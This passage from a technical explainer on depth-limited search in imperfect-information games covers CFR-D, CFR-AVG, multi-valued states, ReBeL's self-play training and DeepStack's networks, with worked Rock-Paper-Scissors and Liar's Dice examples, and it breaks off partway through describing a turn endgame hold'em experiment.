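Each term in the formula for V₁ is linear in player 1's probabilities, and the same is true in general. Once player 2's strategy is fixed, each of player 1's infostates is a separate problem, and what player 1 can win there doesn't depend on how likely the infostate is. The overall value is therefore an average weighted by the infostates' probabilities. Player 2 chooses the strategy that gives the lowest average. The minimum of several linear functions is *concave*, meaning its graph is shaped like a roof made of flat panels. It has no local peaks below the highest point, so a program that keeps moving uphill reaches the maximum.

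A *supergradient* gives the uphill direction. It is the slope of a flat plane that touches the roof at one point and lies nowhere below it. ReBeL's Theorem 1 connects these slopes with the values that CFR uses:

$$v_1(s_1\mid\beta)=V_1(\beta)+\bar g\cdot\hat s_1$$

Here β is the public belief state, and v₁(s₁|β) is the most player 1 can win at infostate s₁ when player 2 plays an equilibrium strategy from β onwards. The vector ḡ is a supergradient of V₁ with respect to player 1's beliefs, and multiplying it by ŝ₁ picks out the entry for s₁. (The proof first extends V₁ to beliefs that don't add up to 1, so that it makes sense to change one probability alone.)

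When player 1 again plays each action with probability 1/3, player 2 replies with Rock. Rock, Paper and Scissors are then worth 0, +1 and −2 to player 1, and the position is worth their average, −1/3. Subtracting that average from each action's value gives slopes of +1/3, +4/3 and −5/3. These are also the regrets that CFR assigns to the three actions, so a CFR update here is a step uphill on the value function.

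This is why a value network returns a value for every infostate instead of one number for the position. One number would be enough in principle, since the slopes can be computed from how that number changes with the beliefs. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues expect no immediate practical benefit from using one number, but suggest it for games with billions of infostates in one public state.

The value function's slopes are not always unique. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) three of its linear pieces meet, and the values (0, +1, −2), (−1, 0, +2) and (+2, −2, 0) are all correct, as is any weighted average of them. ReBeL's network learns an average of the values it is trained on, which is harmless because an average of supergradients is also a supergradient. In *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) also prove that the correct values are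 not always unique, and report that this caused no difficulty in practice.

They also worked out that CFR needs correct values at every position one player could reach by deviating alone, not only at those the current strategies reach, because CFR keeps updating actions that a player has dropped. In tests on three games, depth-limited CFR found strategies with low exploitability only when its value network was nearly optimal.

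### CFR-D

CFR-D (the D stands for decomposition) runs CFR inside the part of the game above the cut. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Regret matching gives both players' current strategies for every infostate above the cut.
2. The program follows these strategies down to each leaf and computes the beliefs there with Bayes' rule.
3. The value network takes each leaf's public belief state and returns a value for every infostate in it.
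4. The program carries these values back up and updates the regrets.

The leaf values change on every iteration because the beliefs change. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors game, the rules give the exact leaf values, so the first iterations can be computed without a network.

On iteration 1, player 1 plays each action with probability 1/3, and player 2's best reply is Rock. Against Rock, player 1's Rock, Paper and Scissors are worth 0, +1 and −2, so the strategy is worth −1/3. The regrets are +1/3, +4/3 and −5/3. Regret matching assigns probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets, so the next strategy is (0.2, 0.8, 0).

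On iteration 2, that strategy would earn 0.8 against Rock, −0.2 against Paper and −1.2 against Scissors, so player 2 replies with Scissors. Against Scissors, Rock, Paper and Scissors are worth +2, −2 and 0. Their regrets are +3.2, −0.8 and +1.2, which brings the totals to 3.53, 0.53 and −0.47. The next strategy is about (0.87, 0.13, 0).

| Iteration | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's reply | Values of Rock, Paper, Scissors | Next strategy |
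|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | Rock | 0, +1, −2 | (0.20, 0.80, 0) |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.80, 0) | Scissors | +2, −2, 0 | (0.87, 0.13, 0) |
| 3 | (0.87, 0.13, 0) | Paper | −1, 0, +2 | (0.47, 0.19, 0.33) |

The strategies swing widely, but the average of the four in the table is already (0.47, 0.36, 0.17). If the leaf values had stayed fixed at 0, +1 and −2, player 1 would have moved towards always choosing Paper.

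*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first poker program to combine this kind of search with a neural network. It proved that if the network's values are off by less than ε and each search runs T iterations of CFR, the strategy's exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. More iterations shrink only the second term, so the bound stays above k₁ε however long the program searches.

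This design requires one network evaluation per leaf on every iteration. Li and Huang kept it in their 2026 real-time solver, whose network also takes the players' probabilities and the public state as input.

### CFR-AVG

The swings in the table are a problem for a network because it has to be accurate over the whole range of possible beliefs, most of which have little to do with good play. Even if the equilibrium beliefs at a leaf are uniform, the beliefs on any single iteration can be almost anything, as long as they average out.

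*CFR-AVG* computes the beliefs from the average strategy so far. In the example, player 1's current strategy goes from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.20, 0.80, 0) to (0.87, 0.13, 0), while the average goes from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.27, 0.57, 0.17) to (0.47, 0.42, 0.11). Since the average approaches equilibrium, the network can specialise in beliefs close to those at equilibrium. The average hardly changes late in the search, so a program could also reuse old network outputs instead of computing new ones on every iteration.

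Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues proved that CFR-AVG has the same 1/√T bound as CFR-D, provided that each leaf's subgame is solved completely on every iteration. A program with a value network runs into a mismatch. The network receives the average beliefs and returns values for them, but the regret update needs values for the current strategy. Giving the network both sets of beliefs worked relatively poorly in preliminary experiments, so ReBeL reconstructs the current values from two successive outputs:

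$$v^t(s_i)=t\,\hat v\big(s_i\mid\beta^{\bar\pi^t}\big)-(t-1)\,\hat v\big(s_i\mid\beta^{\bar\pi^{t-1}}\big)$$

Here v̂ is the network's output and the two β terms are the beliefs at the leaf under the average strategies after t and t − 1 iterations. The formula uses the fact that t times the new average minus t − 1 times the old one equals the current strategy. It is correct if every history has the same value on both iterations. That holds where the game ends, because the payoffs are fixed. At a cut, a change in beliefs can change how the players continue, and therefore the values of the histories.

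In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the formula can be far off. With exact values as the network's outputs, iteration 2 gives 2 × (+2, −2, 0) − (0, +1, −2) = (+4, −5, +2), although no payoff in the game is larger than 2. Nobody has proved that the modified algorithm converges in depth-limited games, and Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues call whether it does an open question.

The modified algorithm was tested on *turn endgame hold'em*, a version of HUNL in which both players automatically check or call through the first two rounds. It approached equilibrium for every combination of bet sizes, stacks and starting beliefs tried, and it did better than CFR-D both with exact leaf values and with a trained network. Surprisingly, the provably sound form of CFR-AVG did worse than CFR-D with exact values.

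They also trained two networks for full HUNL with the same settings apart from the search algorithm, and tested them against Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, the 2016 and 2018 winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Against Baby Tartanian8, the program with modified CFR-AVG won 9 ± 4 mbb per hand and the one with CFR-D lost 10 ± 3. Both programs beat Slumbot, by 45 ± 5 and 39 ± 6 respectively, a difference that could easily be luck. ReBeL's published poker results use the modified form of CFR-AVG.

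### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown, Sandholm and Amos used the other approach in 2018. They keep the ordinary position at the cut and let the opponent make one more decision there. Each option is a complete strategy for the rest of the game, and the program immediately scores the position by that strategy's average result. The opponent has to make the same choice in all positions they can't tell apart. The game is still an ordinary one with a few extra actions at the bottom, so any version of CFR can solve it. Each position has several values, so they call this method *multi-valued states*.

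In Rock-Paper-Scissors, player 2 could choose among three strategies at the cut: always Rock, always Paper and always Scissors. This reproduces the full game, so player 1 finds the mixture (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The result depends on which strategies are included. If player 2 could choose only between always Rock and always Paper, player 1's best mixture would be (0, 0.8, 0.2), which would seem to win 0.4 per game. But an opponent who can also play Scissors would do so and win 1.6 per game.

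The supporting theorem assumes that player 1 follows an equilibrium strategy outside the searched part. To compute player 1's equilibrium strategy in the searched part, it is then enough to know how the outside strategy fares from each leaf against every pure strategy of player 2 that isn't dominated (never better and sometimes worse than another). The search doesn't have to know the outside strategy itself. If the search starts partway through the game, it also needs to know what player 2 could have won at each starting infostate, which prevents player 2 from profiting by earlier deviations.

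In practice, the opponent can be given only a few options at each infostate at the cut. The opponent chooses separately at each one, so ten options at each of 100 infostates give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

The program *Modicum* puts the method into practice in four steps:

1. It computes a rough blueprint for the whole of HUNL with Monte Carlo CFR. The blueprint serves only to value positions, and Modicum never plays it directly.
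2. For the end of the first betting round, it generates ten opponent strategies one at a time. It solves the first round against the options so far, approximates the opponent's best response to the solution, and adds that response to the list.
3. For the end of the second round, it uses four strategies: the blueprint and three distorted copies that fold, call or raise more often. To make the copy that folds more, for example, it multiplies every folding probability by ten and rescales.
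4. During play, it solves to the end of the current round in the first two rounds, and to the end of the game after that.

The blueprint only approximates an equilibrium, so a generated opponent strategy may beat it by more than any strategy could beat a true equilibrium. Modicum would then play too cautiously. Brown, Sandholm and Amos suggest letting both players choose a strategy at the cut, or lowering the opponent's values to compensate. Pluribus lets every player choose.

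They tested the method on flop hold'em, a version of HUNL that ends after the second round and is small enough to measure exploitability exactly. Their program's precomputed strategy covered bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and player 1 bet three quarters of the pot. With one value per position, searching for a reply was worse than treating the bet as one of those two sizes. Adding values quickly reduced exploitability, and with 16 it came close to that of a program whose precomputed strategy included the three-quarter bet. Solving to the end of the game would have required a subgame about 10,000 times larger.

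These are Modicum's results in full HUNL, in mbb per hand with 95% confidence intervals:

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per position | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

The margins in the last row are small, and the advantage of several values over one is clear only against Baby Tartanian8. Modicum took only 700 core-hours to prepare, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8 and about 250,000 for Slumbot. It plays on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory at about 20 seconds a hand. A version that used a small neural network instead of simulated hands for the second-round values beat Baby Tartanian8 by 2 ± 9 and took 31 seconds a hand.

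Modicum also won 570 and 1,377 mbb per hand against two opponents similar to the one Lisý and Bowling had used to beat earlier programs. Both opponents could bet at only a few points in the hand, so these results rule out some weaknesses but do not test for others.

### Comparing the two methods

| | Public belief states | Multi-valued states |
|---|---|---|
| What the program needs beforehand | A network that is accurate for any beliefs | A blueprint close to equilibrium |
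| Leaf evaluations per search | One per leaf on every iteration | One per leaf |
| Network input and output in HUNL | Over 2,000 and over 1,000 numbers | 34 and 4 numbers |
| Way to gain precision | A better network | More values per position, at proportional cost |

Monte Carlo CFR may change the strategy millions of times in one search, so belief-state values are impractical for it. Their training data also take more computation to generate, because each example requires computing an equilibrium instead of a best response. Brown, Sandholm and Amos estimate the difference at roughly a thousandfold in large games. DeepStack's training took over a million core-hours.

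They also pointed out that DeepStack had never beaten a leading program. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) reported that their reimplementation of DeepStack lost to Slumbot, but that *Supremus*, an improved program with the same kind of network, beat Slumbot by a very large margin. Together with ReBeL's win of 45 mbb per hand over Slumbot, this suggests that DeepStack's weakness came from the details of its design and not from its use of beliefs.

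The main advantage of belief states is that they need no blueprint. A program learning from scratch has no good strategy from which to build the opponent's options, so multi-valued states can't easily support learning from self-play. Belief-state values hold for any strategies that lead to the position, including those the program learns later.

The two methods are also more closely related than they look. Kovařík and colleagues showed that multi-valued states amount to a value function that is optimal against a limited set of strategies. Each stored opponent strategy is one panel of the roof. With only a few panels, the roof is never too low but may be too high in places, as it was when player 2 had no Scissors option.

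### Learning the continuations

Modicum's distortions (fold more, call more, raise more) come from knowledge of poker. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) introduces SePoT, a method that learns its distortions instead. SePoT runs alongside Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a self-play method that trains a strategy network without search and has reached expert human level at the board game Stratego. At each training step, SePoT records the direction in which the strategy network has just shifted and moves the most similar of its stored distortions in that direction. A second network uses the games RNaD already plays to learn how much a player would win from each position with each distortion.

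At the cut, SePoT scores a position by its value under the distortion that is worst for the searching player, given the current beliefs. This turns multi-valued states into a function of beliefs, and that function could provide training examples for a network like DeepStack's without any search.

The strategy network alone leaves plenty of room for improvement. In one late position of Battleships on a 5 × 5 board, only five squares are worth shooting at, but after three days of training the RNaD network chose one of them less than 45% of the time. Adding search helped most in Battleships. Against RNaD alone, SePoT gained an average of 0.84 points per game on the 5 × 5 board and 0.42 on a 7 × 7 board, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards. SePoT searches only when the subgame has at most 100,000 histories, and most Goofspiel subgames are larger.

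Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, dealt with the size limit by grouping infostates. Their program, LAMIR, learns its own simplified model of the game, with at most L groups of infostates per player in each public state, and lets both players choose a distortion at the cut. A search D moves deep, with |A| actions per player and T distortions, has at most

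$$L^2\,|A|^{2D}\,T^2$$

final positions. The distortions enter as T² because every pair of choices needs its own value. LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of its Goofspiel games against RNaD, depending on the number of cards and the way it grouped infostates. It isn't suited to poker, because its model leaves out chance events such as dealing cards.

### Where to cut and which bets to include

A deeper search relies less on estimates, but the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. In a five-card version of Goofspiel, Kubíček and colleagues found that looking two or three moves ahead gave a clearly less exploitable strategy than looking one move ahead, while two and three gave similar results.

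Poker has natural places to stop, because each betting round ends with new shared cards. The main programs cut in different places:

| Program | Preflop | Flop | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | End of the round, then start of the flop for the last few iterations | Start of the turn | End of the game |
| Libratus | No search, stored strategy | No search, stored strategy | End of the game |
| Modicum | End of the round | End of the round | End of the game |
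| ReBeL | End of the round | End of the round | End of the round |

Searching to the start of the next round takes much more computation than stopping at the end of the current one, because each possible new card leads to a separate position. DeepStack could search that far, and could search from the turn to the end of the game, because it grouped similar hands on the river and ran CFR on a graphics card. ReBeL doesn't group hands and runs CFR on a single processor thread, so it always stops at the end of the round.

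ReBeL therefore depends on its network more than DeepStack does. DeepStack needed values for three kinds of position, at the end of the first round and the start of the second and third. ReBeL needs values for six, at the end of each of the first three rounds and the start of each of the last three. The values for earlier positions depend on those for later ones, so errors have more chances to build up.

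Bet sizes matter even more for the size of the search. Moravčík and colleagues estimate that looking four actions ahead reduces HUNL from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷, which is still far too many. DeepStack therefore considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and an all-in bet. This leaves about 10⁷ decision points, which a single graphics card solves in under five seconds. The error bound doesn't apply to this reduced search, because it assumes that every legal bet is included.

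ReBeL's bet sizes are fractions of the pot that the researchers chose from ordinary poker practice. In turn endgame hold'em, the first raise in a round can be half the pot, the whole pot or all-in, and later raises can be three quarters of the pot or all-in. During training, the program shifts each size at random by up to a tenth of the pot, so that the network trains on more than a few fixed amounts.

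Opponents can still bet any amount. Modicum solves a new subgame after every opposing bet, aiming to leave the opponent no better off than if they had bet one of the sizes Modicum had considered. DeepStack updates only its own probabilities and a list of what the opponent could expect to win with each hand, and these updates don't require the opponent's actual bet or a rounded version of it.

### Opponents who make mistakes after the cut

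Belief-state values assume that both players play perfectly after the cut, while multi-valued states assume that the opponent picks the most damaging of the available continuations. Both assumptions protect the program against a strong opponent, but neither lets it plan to exploit mistakes the opponent makes after the cut.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates the loss with a small game of Battleships. Each player hides a single-square ship on a 2 × 2 board, and they take turns shooting. If both play well, Player 1, who shoots first, scores 0.25 on average, where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. If the opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, Player 1 can win every game by hiding the ship there. A search that covers only the placement and then assumes perfect shooting values all four squares equally. An earlier method designed to exploit known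 opponents scored only 0.25 when its search included one or two of the opponent's moves, and 1 when it included three.

The ABD method starts from a model of the opponent and a number p, the probability that the model is right. It builds a game with two copies. In one, which comes up with probability p, the opponent follows the model. In the other, the opponent plays as well as possible and knows what the program is trying to do. The program has no information about which copy it is in. At the cut, both players choose from short lists of strategies, except that the modelled opponent's list contains only the model. The program estimates the values at the cut by simulating the rest of the game, so they include the effect of the opponent's later mistakes.

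Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model. Values in between allow some risk. For example, if one move in tic-tac-toe beats the modelled opponent but loses to a perfect one, and another draws with both, the first is better when p is more than 0.5. ABD provably finds the best compromise for a given p if the lists contain every undominated pure strategy, but such lists are far too long in practice. On a 5 × 5 Battleships board with two two-square ships, each would contain roughly 10²⁵ strategies.

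With short lists, ABD found the winning placement in the small Battleships game at every search depth. In Leduc poker, Milec and colleagues compared it with the earlier method at p = 1. One opponent never bet or called in the first round and never checked or folded in the second. ABD won 2.3 chips per hand against this opponent, and the earlier method won 1. Both methods won 5 against an opponent that did the reverse. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, ABD won 2.54 and the earlier method won 2.48. So ABD's gain over the earlier method is large when the opponent's mistakes come after the cut and small otherwise.

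ABD also handled a 5 × 5 board with more than 10⁵⁰ possible histories, again placing a ship in the corner that the opponent neglected. When the opponent shot at that corner 5% of the time, ABD found the right placement in 83 of 100 trials with one simulated game per history, and in all 100 with five.

These opponents all had simple, deliberate flaws, and ABD received an exact model of each. The experiments don't address learning a model from a limited number of hands. Short lists of strategies at the cut also weaken the protection against strong opponents. In Leduc poker, where the program could choose between only two, one very passive and one very aggressive, no value of p produced an unexploitable strategy.

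## Training the value network by self-play: the ReBeL procedure

A depth-limited search needs good values at the points where it stops. In Rock-Paper-Scissors these follow from the rules, but in poker they come from a network trained on examples that each pair a public belief state (PBS) with the correct value for every infostate. These examples aren't available in advance, because computing one for an early position would require solving most of the game. ReBeL generates them by playing against itself.

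### One pass through the algorithm

Brown and colleagues start each self-play game at the opening PBS, where both players' hands have their dealt probabilities, and repeat these steps:

1. Build a subgame that starts at the current PBS and stops at a fixed depth, which is two actions in Liar's Dice and the end of the betting round in poker.
2. Draw a random iteration number between 1 and T, the number of iterations the search will run.
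3. Run T iterations of CFR. On every iteration, the network supplies the values at the leaves.
4. On the iteration drawn in step 2, follow the current strategies down to a leaf and note the PBS there.
5. Average the values of the root infostates over all iterations, and store the root PBS with these averages as a training example.
6. Make the PBS from step 4 the new root and return to step 1, unless the game is over.

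The root values make good training targets because the search looks ahead, combining the network's values for positions a few moves later with the exact payoffs of any lines that end inside the subgame. When training starts, the network's outputs are random, and only subgames that reach the end of the game give sound values. Training on these values makes the network more accurate for late positions. Searches that start one step earlier then have good leaf values, and accuracy spreads back towards the opening.

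Training the network on its own later estimates in this way is called *bootstrapping*. Brown and colleagues mention the alternative of training on what the players actually won. A single poker result depends heavily on luck and covers only the two hands in play, whereas one search gives values for all 1,326 possible hands. However, bootstrapping introduces bias, since errors in the leaf values pass into the targets.

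ReBeL averages the values across iterations because they swing as much from one iteration to the next as the strategies do. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, player 1's results on the first three iterations were −0.33, −1.2 and −0.87, although the game is worth 0. Their average approaches the right value only as the regrets shrink.

The program continues self-play from a leaf reached on a randomly chosen iteration, because the beliefs at the leaves change on every iteration and the network has to be accurate for all of them. If the program always continued from the final average strategy, it would never train on the beliefs that arise along the way. The experiments use Linear CFR, so the program draws iteration t with probability proportional to t. With 1,024 iterations, the first ten together have about a 0.01% chance of being drawn. With CFR-AVG, the current strategies still choose the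 leaf, but the beliefs there come from the average strategies.

In each subgame, the program picks one of the two players at random and, on each of that player's moves, replaces the strategy's choice with a random action 25% of the time. Without this, the network would get no training on positions that the current strategies avoid. The network might undervalue one of these positions, and CFR would then keep avoiding it, so nothing would correct the mistake.

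The other player keeps to the strategy because CFR only needs values for positions that one player can reach by deviating alone. The method would still be correct if both explored, but it would waste computation on positions reached only when both players deviate.

The fixed depth is a simplification. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles that began as an adaptation of ReBeL and now enlarges its subgame step by step within a computing budget.

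### A short game of Liar's Dice

Suppose each player rolls one four-sided die, and 4 is wild. There are eight possible bids, from "one 1" up to "two 4s". The winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. At the start, each face has probability 1/4 for both players. The strategies below are invented for illustration.

The first subgame covers player 1's opening bid and player 2's reply. The program draws iteration 600 as the one to leave from. On that iteration, player 1 opens with "one 3" with these probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the new beliefs:

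| Player 1's die | Belief before | Chance of bidding "one 3" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 3/7 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 2/7 |

The products add up to 0.35, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Suppose player 2 then replies "two 3s" with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 for the four faces. These probabilities add up to 1, so they are also the new beliefs about player 2's die.

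To choose the bids, the program draws a die for each player from the beliefs at the root and follows the strategies for those dice. It draws new dice at the start of the next subgame. The individual deal doesn't matter, because the training example describes the whole PBS.

In the next subgame, player 1 can challenge or bid "two 4s", and after "two 4s" player 2 can only challenge. The game therefore ends inside this subgame, so the search doesn't need the network. "Two 3s" is true if each die shows a 3 or a 4, and player 2's die does so with probability 0.8. "Two 4s" is true only if both dice show 4.

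| Player 1's die | Challenge | Bid "two 4s" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | −0.4 |

So player 1 challenges with a 1, 2 or 3 and bids "two 4s" with a 4. The same calculation for player 2 gives values of −3/7, −3/7, +3/7 and −1/7. Weighted by the beliefs, player 1's values average −0.09 and player 2's average +0.09, which sum to zero as they should. CFR approaches these eight values as it iterates, and the program stores them with the PBS.

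The same bids could have led to other beliefs. If player 2 had replied "two 3s" equally often with every die, a 3 or a 4 would be worth 0 to player 1 instead of −0.6 or −0.4. A network trained on only one set of beliefs for this position would give CFR the wrong values on most iterations.

The stored example improves the opening bid only after training on it has changed the network. The next search from the opening PBS then gets better values at the leaf "one 3, two 3s". The longest game in this version has nine actions and passes through five subgames, so accurate values have to propagate back across four cuts.

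### The networks and their settings

The poker network takes 2,660 inputs. Of these, 2,652 describe the beliefs about the players' hands, 1,326 for each player. The other eight are the player whose values the network should return, the player to act, the size of the pot relative to the stacks, and the five shared cards. The network returns 1,326 values, one for each hand that the player being valued could hold.

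| Setting | Poker (HUNL) | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 6 layers of 1,536 units | 2 layers of 256 units |
| Examples per epoch | 2,560,000 | 25,600 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| Epochs | 1,750 | 1,000 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.0003, halved every 800 epochs | 0.0003, halved every 400 epochs |
| Exploration | 25% | 25% |

The poker network trains for 1,750 epochs, each a fixed number of examples, for a total of about 4.5 billion examples, counting repeats. The program samples them uniformly from a buffer that holds the latest 12 million. The earliest examples are nearly useless because a randomly initialized network supplied their leaf values, so the program deletes half the buffer after 20 epochs.

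The training loss is the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few extreme values don't dominate. Plain squared error did worse in preliminary experiments.

During training, the starting stacks vary between $5,000 and $25,000, although the tests always use $20,000. One network covers every stage of the hand and learns the value of positions where both players have bet everything and the remaining cards only need to be dealt. Earlier poker programs looked up the values of these positions in precomputed tables, which reduces noise in the training targets.

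Li, Fang and Huang (2024) rebuilt this training procedure as a baseline for their own method, *RL-CFR*. In their version, a full hand passes through up to seven roots: the start and end of each of the first three betting rounds, and the start of the river. The roots at the end of a round contain no decisions, only the next deal of cards.

They also corrected the network's outputs before passing them to CFR. CFR assumes a zero-sum game, where the two players' values for a position must sum to zero, but a network's estimates rarely do so exactly. They averaged the outputs for hands that must have the same value as well.

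Their network had about 18 million parameters and trained on 60 million positions, using 250 iterations of Discounted CFR per search. It did worse than the original against the benchmark program Slumbot, which they attributed to generating fewer samples.

### The optional policy network and the warm start

CFR normally starts from uniform play and spends its early iterations on very poor strategies. ReBeL can skip some of these iterations by starting from the output of a *policy network*, which takes a PBS and returns a strategy for every infostate. Each search produces many training examples for this network, because the program stores the average strategy at every public state in the subgame, whereas the value network is trained only on the root. With up to nine actions per hand, the policy targets are nine times as large as the value targets, so the program stores them at reduced precision.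 Brown and colleagues trained a policy network only for poker.

CFR needs regrets to continue from, and a strategy alone doesn't contain any. To *warm start* the search, the program takes these steps:

1. It computes each player's best response to the other's suggested strategy.
2. From these best responses, it works out the regret of every action.
3. It multiplies the regrets by 15, as if CFR had already run 15 iterations.
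4. It enters the suggested strategy into the average as if both players had used it in all 15.

CFR then continues from there. An earlier technique used a softened best response, but it needed careful tuning to work well.

Starting a search from a better policy may reduce the number of iterations it needs. It may also help the value network by narrowing the range of beliefs it has to evaluate. The method doesn't need either benefit to be correct, because the value network can learn without a policy network.

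### What Theorem 2 proves

ReBeL's claim to converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game depends on its Theorem 2. The theorem replaces the network with an idealised memory, which returns the most recent value stored for a PBS, or 0 if nothing is stored. If every search runs T iterations of CFR and the program plays an unlimited number of games, the error of these values is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}$$

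for every PBS that can come up in play, where C depends on the game.

The proof starts at the end of the game. CFR solves a subgame with no cut, like the last one in the Liar's Dice example, without using the memory, so the subgame's values are within the bound from the first visit.

The next case is a subgame whose leaves are the roots of these final subgames. Its first CFR iteration always uses the same strategy, so the beliefs at its leaves on that iteration are always the same. The program eventually moves on to each of those leaves from that iteration, and the memory then holds good values for them. This fixes the regrets from iteration 1 and therefore the strategy on iteration 2, whose leaves get good values in the same way, and so on through all T iterations. Every later search from this root then has good values at every leaf on every iteration, so its root values are also good by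 the theorem for CFR-D. The same reasoning applies to the subgames one cut earlier, and so on back to the start of the game.

This argument depends on two of ReBeL's design choices. Sampling the next leaf from a random iteration means that any iteration's leaves can be visited, and exploration means that leaves one player's strategy avoids can be visited too. Leaves that neither player's strategy reaches have no effect on CFR. The argument also requires CFR to be deterministic, because the memory only helps if exactly the same beliefs come up again.

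A real program cannot use such a memory. The small version of Liar's Dice above has only about a thousand infostates. With 1,024 iterations per search and four cuts, however, the last position of its longest game could come with up to 1,024⁴ different sets of beliefs, or about a trillion. A network avoids storing them by estimating values for beliefs it has never seen, and the theorem doesn't cover that step. Three things remain unproved:

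- **That the network becomes accurate.** Training on one PBS also changes the network's output for others, so a value that was right can become wrong again. The targets keep moving too, since they depend on the network itself.
- **That a finite amount of play is enough.** The proof gives no number of games after which the values are good.
- **That the version used in poker converges.** The poker program uses the modified form of CFR-AVG, for which no proof exists.

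*Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) warns that wrong predictions by a value network of this kind can lead to a highly exploitable strategy.

The bound is also weak when searches are short. *BluffJAX* (2026) trained ReBeL on 2,000 subgames with only two CFR iterations in each. By the 1/√T rule, the bound then allows about 23 times as much error as with the 1,024 iterations of the original Liar's Dice experiments. Results from such a small run are weak evidence about what the method can do.

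### How DeepStack trained its networks

DeepStack used the same kind of value function three years earlier, but Moravčík and colleagues trained it on poker situations they generated at random and solved, not on positions reached in play. They describe this as learning from self-play, presumably because CFR plays both sides of every situation it solves.

Each situation needs shared cards, a pot size, and a probability for every hand each player might hold. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* describes how to generate them. The program first picks one of five ranges of pot size, which the researchers chose to resemble the pots older poker programs played for, and then picks an amount within that range. It deals the shared cards at random and sorts the possible hands by strength. Then it splits the total probability of 1 at random between the weaker and the stronger half of the hands, and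 keeps splitting each part the same way within its half until every hand has its own probability.

With four hands, for instance, the weaker half might get probability 0.7 and the stronger half 0.3. Splitting again could give 0.1 and 0.6 to the two weaker hands and 0.2 and 0.1 to the two stronger ones. Real betting often leaves a player with mostly strong or mostly weak hands, and repeated splitting produces such cases. Drawing a separate random number for each hand would be simpler but would rarely produce them, because with more than a thousand hands the differences would average out and the stronger half would get close to 0.5 almost every time.

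The team then trained the networks from the end of the game backwards:

1. It solved 10 million turn positions to the end of the game, allowing only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, and trained the turn network on the results.
2. It solved 1 million flop positions with a depth-limited search that used the turn network at its leaves, and trained the flop network on those.
3. For the end of the first betting round, it averaged the flop network's values over all 22,100 possible flops in 10 million positions, and trained a small extra network on the averages.

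This follows the same order as the proof of Theorem 2, but in the proof each stage is finished before the next begins. ReBeL trains all the stages together, so its early-game targets are poor until the late-game values have improved.

The turn and flop networks had seven hidden layers of 500 units. A clustering program grouped similar hands into 1,000 buckets, and the networks took as input the probability of each bucket rather than of each hand. A final calculation made the two players' values sum to zero. If the network's estimates implied that a position was worth +0.30 of the pot to one player and −0.20 to the other, this calculation subtracted half the sum, 0.05, from every value, giving +0.25 and −0.25.

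The turn network's average loss was 0.026 of the pot on positions it had not trained on, and the flop network's was 0.034. The flop network had a tenth as much training data as the turn network, and its loss on that data was only 0.008, so it had partly memorised its examples. Some of the measured loss may not be real error, since a position can have several equilibria with different values.

| | DeepStack | ReBeL | Li and colleagues' version of ReBeL |
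|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training positions | Random generator | Self-play | Self-play |
| How the network sees hands | 1,000 buckets per player | Every hand | Every hand |
| Networks | 3, for different stages | 1 | 1 |
| Training positions | 10 million turn, 1 million flop, 10 million preflop | Buffer of 12 million, constantly refilled | 60 million in total |

Brown and colleagues liken DeepStack's approach of training on randomly generated positions to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. Most such positions would never occur in a real game, so the network uses much of its capacity on cases that don't matter. DeepStack compensated by building poker knowledge into the buckets, the pot sizes and the splitting by hand strength, but that knowledge doesn't transfer to other games. The random generator does have an advantage over self-play. Its training set doesn't depend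 on how well the program currently plays, so a poor early strategy can't cause part of the game to be neglected in training.

### The turn endgame hold'em experiment

Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a strategy for full HUNL, so Brown and colleagues tested the training procedure on turn endgame hold'em, in which each player has already put $1,000 into the pot and play starts at the third betting round. For one choice of stacks and bet sizes, this game has about 2 × 10¹¹ infostates.

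During training, the stacks varied between $5,000 and $50,000, and the bet sizes and shared cards varied as well. The researchers then measured exploitability for a single case, with $20,000 stacks, the standard bet sizes and the shared cards 3♠ 7♥ 10♦ K♠. They compared four sources of leaf values, always using CFR-AVG for the search:

- **Perfect values.** An exact solver valued every leaf on every iteration, which shows how well the search could do with a flawless network.
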